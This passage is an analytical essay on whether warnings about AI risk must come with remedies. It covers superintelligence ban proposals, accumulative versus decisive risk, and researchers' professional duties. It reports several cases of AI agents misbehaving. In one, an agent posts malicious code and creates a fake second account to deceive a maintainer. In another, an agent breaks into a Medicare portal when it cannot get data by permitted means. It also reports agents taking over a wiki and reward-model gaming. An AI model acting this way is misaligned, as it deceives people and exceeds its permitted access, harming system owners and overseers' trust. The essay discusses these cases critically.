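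The bus comparison doesn't address Huang's objection, because he disputes the 10% figure. Bus companies can count crashes, but there are no past superintelligences to count. The comparison also assumes that passengers lose little by staying off the bus, and many people think giving up more advanced AI would mean losing a lot. But Huang was asking for evidence, and Hinton could not have satisfied him by adding a remedy. According to Constantin, Huang said in the same interview that AI laboratories should not ship systems they don't control. So the two men agree that a company must be able to control what it sells, whether or not its critics know how to do so.

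Some of the evidence has become more concrete. At the November event, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings of their answers, described a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent created a second account, posed as a user and argued for accepting the code. This is close to the proof of concept that the commenter with the red-team analogy wanted. It demonstrates that an agent will deceive people to finish a task, but it is much weaker support for Christiano's forecast of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

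Christiano, too, has identified a hazard and supplied part of a remedy. Field reports that he and Hinton regard training on human ratings as a temporary band-aid, because a model can learn to earn high scores without adopting the goals its developers intended. Christiano's work on a remedy is a reason to listen to him on the subject, but his forecast would be no less likely to come true if he had never done that work.

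Other critics think warnings of catastrophe do harm by distracting people from problems they could be fixing now. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that "we shouldn't let the bugbear of existential risk detract us" from more immediate harms. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Are large language models worth it?* (2025) that Kapoor has since said publicly that he regrets the word "detract". Carlini argues that people who are good at studying one kind of harm often can't switch to another, and says he wants to recruit researchers who are now making models more capable. This answers the critics well when applied to researchers, but is less convincing for legislators, who may have time to pass only one AI law in a session.

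### A halt as the remedy

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent most of two decades looking for a technical way to make such systems safe. It did not find one, and they now propose that nobody build them. Under their proposal, governments would sign a treaty, put the most powerful chips in data centres that inspectors can monitor, and be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

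This is a mitigation, and it is far more specific than "be careful". Someone can reject it as too drastic, or because they don't believe the argument for the danger, but they can't fault the book for offering no mitigation. Carlini mostly disagrees with the book, but he thinks people who dismiss it as science fiction ought to have counterarguments.

The following month the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a much shorter proposal, signed by Hinton and thousands of others. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The statement didn't explain who would enforce the prohibition. Dean Ball, who had recently worked on AI policy at the White House, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. He also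 pointed out that somebody would have to do the research needed to show that superintelligence was safe, perhaps a government monopoly with dangers of its own.

Ball's objection would be fair against a draft law, but the statement was closer to a petition. Its signatories wanted to show how many people with very different politics agreed on the aim. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria also asked for a halt before anyone had written rules to enforce it. But almost nobody was trying to build mirror bacteria, while several of the world's richest companies were trying to build superintelligence, so enforcement matters much more for AI.

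Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar supplied many of the missing details in September 2026 with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- a permanent ban on any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity
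- a pause in developing the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules
- federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system
- penalties that in some cases reach 20 years in prison

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking only for himself, said that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". The bill has little chance of passing Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

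Critics of the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence include people who want AI regulated. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, wrote that the bill "goes too far" (Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). He thought a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, might be necessary, but he opposed a "permanent, unilateral ban". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit.

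If that is right, the ban would take away benefits people already have, because it would cover models they use at work every day. A ban on systems nobody has built takes away only possible future benefits, as with mirror bacteria, so a smaller danger can justify it. The sponsors could answer this objection by redrafting the definition, without discovering how to make superintelligence safe.

### When rivals carry on

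Marcus's word "unilateral" raises a harder problem, because a halt that rivals ignore may not reduce the danger at all.

Suppose that only the first superintelligence matters, because whoever builds it gets far ahead of everyone else. A careful company has a 40% chance of being first and, if it is, a 5% chance of losing control. Its careless rivals have a 60% chance of being first and a 20% chance of losing control. The overall chance of disaster is 14%. If the careful company alone stops, one of the rivals will certainly be first, and the chance of disaster rises to 20%.

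The result reverses if every superintelligence is dangerous in its own right. Suppose two companies will each build one, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing control of it. The chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If one company stops and the other continues, that chance falls by nearly half, to 10%.

People who favour carrying on usually assume something like the first case. According to Kennedy, Hinton isn't convinced by Anthropic's argument for pressing ahead in case China gets there first, and would rather slow everything down. He could be right, even with the numbers in the example. A careful company's halt would reduce the danger if it persuaded other companies or governments to slow down, and the extra time cut the rivals' chance of losing control from 20% to below 14%. The rivals may also be careless because they are in a race.

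Whether a halt by one country is a mitigation depends on how rivals respond. A halt that everyone observes certainly is one, for as long as it lasts. Sanders asked for a global pause when he announced the bill, but Congress can't impose one, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty for this reason. Their plan has an advantage over a ban on mirror bacteria, because a large data centre is harder to hide than a laboratory bench. But better training methods let people do more with fewer chips, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites.

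It is reasonable to ask people who propose a halt how they would deal with rivals, because the answer affects whether the halt would help. But an expert on neural networks may know nothing about arms control. Hinton's research does not equip him to negotiate with China, just as Doll's research on smoking did not equip him to set the tobacco tax.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

A ban on superintelligence is a response to one kind of catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or a collapse from which people never recover:

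- On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over.
- On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some further event causes a collapse.

Her example of a decisive catastrophe is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over factories and power grids to make more, and gets rid of people because they might switch it off. She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined 2040 in which fake news has made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everybody, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but in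 this one weakened markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and governments too busy at home to cooperate drift into wars.

An accumulative catastrophe builds up slowly, as a chronic harm does, but ends suddenly, like the collapse of a roof that has been overloaded for years. This distinction therefore doesn't quite match the one between acute and chronic harm.

Kasirzadeh thinks the two kinds of risk need "different, complementary" governance. For decisive risks, she recommends central control, with international monitoring of advanced AI, emergency plans, and strict rules for AI development, much as governments try to limit nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do to detect threats to the whole banking system.

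The distinction does support different responses. The Sanders and Casar ban on superintelligence would do nothing to prevent her 2040 scenario, which needs only large numbers of ordinary AI systems. A regulator watching the job market would probably notice a runaway superintelligence too late. Hinton similarly thinks, Fortune reports, that signatures on authentic videos could probably deal with fakes, but that "the solution to that problem doesn't solve the other problems".

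The accumulative hypothesis also makes warnings without remedies more useful. A researcher who documents one harm, such as bias in a model's training data, usually can't tell how it will combine with unemployment or hacking, but a body that collects hundreds of such reports might. If that body accepted only reports that included a remedy, it would miss many of the harms it needs to consider together.

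But monitoring only finds hazards, and somebody still has to act on what it reveals. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds are, so a regulator who followed her advice wouldn't yet know when to intervene. To the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, she replies that the complexity is realistic and can guide the monitoring. That may be true, but a realistic scenario can still be very unlikely. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. Her thought experiment shows how such a collapse could happen but gives little idea of how probable it is, and she asks for computer simulations to investigate further.

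Her paper also suggests why people who warn about AI often talk past each other. She quotes a 2023 interview in which Hinton said his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he didn't consider "existentially serious". If harms like those Gebru describes can add up to a catastrophe, she and Hinton may be worried about different ways it could happen.

### What professional rules ask of researchers

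Most AI researchers do not predict extinction or run companies, but they are subject to professional rules about hazards in their own work. Those rules use different verbs to describe what researchers should do about such hazards.

The ACM's code of ethics uses stronger verbs for reporting risks and undoing harm than for preventing harm. Under the code, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle if leaders don't act on a risk. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the code requires people to keep reassessing them as the system evolves in use, or else the system "should not be deployed".

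NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to submit a checklist with each paper. One item is whether the paper discusses the work's possible good and bad effects on society. If there is a direct path from the research to a harmful use, the authors "should point it out". If there are harmful effects, they "could also discuss possible mitigation strategies", such as providing defences in addition to attacks. A researcher who discovers a new way to make a chatbot explain how to build a bomb should therefore describe the danger, but can publish without including a defence.

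Requiring researchers to supply a defence would keep attacks unpublished until somebody had found one that worked, even though publishing an attack is one way to get more people working on a defence. The requirement is attractive because attackers also read conference papers, but coordinated disclosure is a better protection when an attack works on products people are using.

The checklist is stricter with researchers who release something dangerous themselves. Those who publish a model or dataset with a high risk of misuse "should" release it with safeguards, such as conditions that users must accept. Such a release creates a new hazard, unlike a paper describing a weakness that already exists in someone else's model.

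### "You made the problem"

Carlini asked for much more than the checklist does when he addressed the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2025. Two months earlier, after he gave a similar talk to cryptographers, one of them asked why he was trying to recruit people who hadn't made the problem and only wanted to work on their proofs. Carlini had no great counterargument, but he told the language-model researchers that they had no such excuse: "You made the problem, it's your job to fix it."

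This argument rests on having caused the harm, one of Miller's grounds for responsibility, and it would apply no matter who first noticed the danger.

Carlini didn't expect every researcher to fix everything. He said he didn't know how to do effective research on AI systems that pursue harmful goals, and wouldn't write about the job market because he isn't an economist. He now spends about half his time on dangers he would once have called science fiction, including models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. By his rough count, 80% of the papers at the conference were about making models better, and 10% to 20% were about safety. He feared being remembered for work like improving cigarettes in the 1950s.

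"You made the problem" is truer of some people in that audience than of others. A team that trained a leading model did much more to create the danger than a student who tested how well it translates Welsh. The student might meet a fair share of the duty by carefully describing the model's failures, while the team may owe months of work. Carlini's standard is also hard on people who entered the field to make it safer, though they are already doing what he asks. He disclosed that he would benefit financially if language models succeed. If anything, this makes his argument more credible, because the argument puts the burden on people like him.

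European law makes the company that provides an AI model responsible for mitigating its risks. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must test their models, including by attacking them, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures" without undue delay.

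That last phrase requires more than the reporting laws discussed earlier. A company that reports an incident under California's SB 53 doesn't have to name a remedy. Under Article 55, the report should include possible remedies, which is reasonable because the company reporting the incident built the model and can change it.

| Rule | Who it covers | On reporting | On mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
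| ACM code | Computing professionals | Major risks "must be reported" | Care "should be taken"; those responsible for harm "are obliged to" undo or mitigate it |
| NeurIPS checklist | Authors of papers | Authors "should" point out a direct path to harm | Authors "could" discuss mitigations |
| Article 55 | Providers of the riskiest general-purpose models | Providers "shall" report serious incidents | Providers "shall" assess and mitigate |

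Article 55 places no duties on an outside critic who only publishes warnings. If the critic is also a computing professional who writes papers for NeurIPS, the most strongly worded provisions that apply are about reporting.

### The Medicare breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to work out what its duties were after one of its agents broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) assembles a timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident that the Australian government later released. Dates below are in Australian time.

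| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, researching medical spending, breaks into a Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw |
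| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator learn of it |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angrier about the delay in disclosure than about the incident itself, and said it took "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI took 83 days to tell anyone in Australia, including 29 days after its own staff had recorded the incident.

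The two hazards needed different remedies. The first was a flaw in the portal that let an outsider run instructions on the server without a password. Only Services Australia could repair it, and for 83 days any criminal who found the flaw could have used it. The second, which only OpenAI could address, was an agent that broke into government websites when it couldn't get data by permitted means.

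OpenAI's email about the flaw in the portal was much like a good report from an independent security researcher. It described the flaw, listed what the model had accessed, and offered evidence and a briefing. If a student had stumbled on the flaw and sent the same email to the same address the next day, Australians would have thanked the student. But because OpenAI's agent had already broken in, the company owed a prompt call to somebody senior, a full account of what the agent had done, a search for other victims and a change to its own systems, though not a new portal for Medicare.

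OpenAI has since accepted most of this. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. According to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Kwon promised immediate notice of future breaches and more monitoring during training, and said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He said OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". An Anthropic executive said at the same hearing that his company would have told the government within days.

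Kwon's lesson also applies to the demand for solutions. A company that waits until it fully understands a breach delays its warning, and one that waits for a fix would usually delay it longer. Services Australia could start securing the portal whether or not OpenAI knew why the agent had misbehaved. It began within days of reading the email, while its staff were still checking whether the flaw was real.

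The Australian government was slow too. The email sat unread for a day and a half, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI could have avoided some of this delay by phoning, but a government also needs somebody whose job is to pass such warnings on.

Another incident raises the question of what duties OpenAI's employees had. Reuters reported that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing unintended model behavior.

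A common standard would help with borderline cases, such as an agent that tries to enter a restricted system and gives up. When its agents took over a website, OpenAI didn't need such a standard to know that it should tell the owners. OpenAI's employees had less power than the company, so they owed less. Under the ACM's code, they had to report a major risk to the appropriate people and might have had to go outside the company if its leaders did nothing. Those who spoke to Reuters supplied no remedy, but OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the story appeared.
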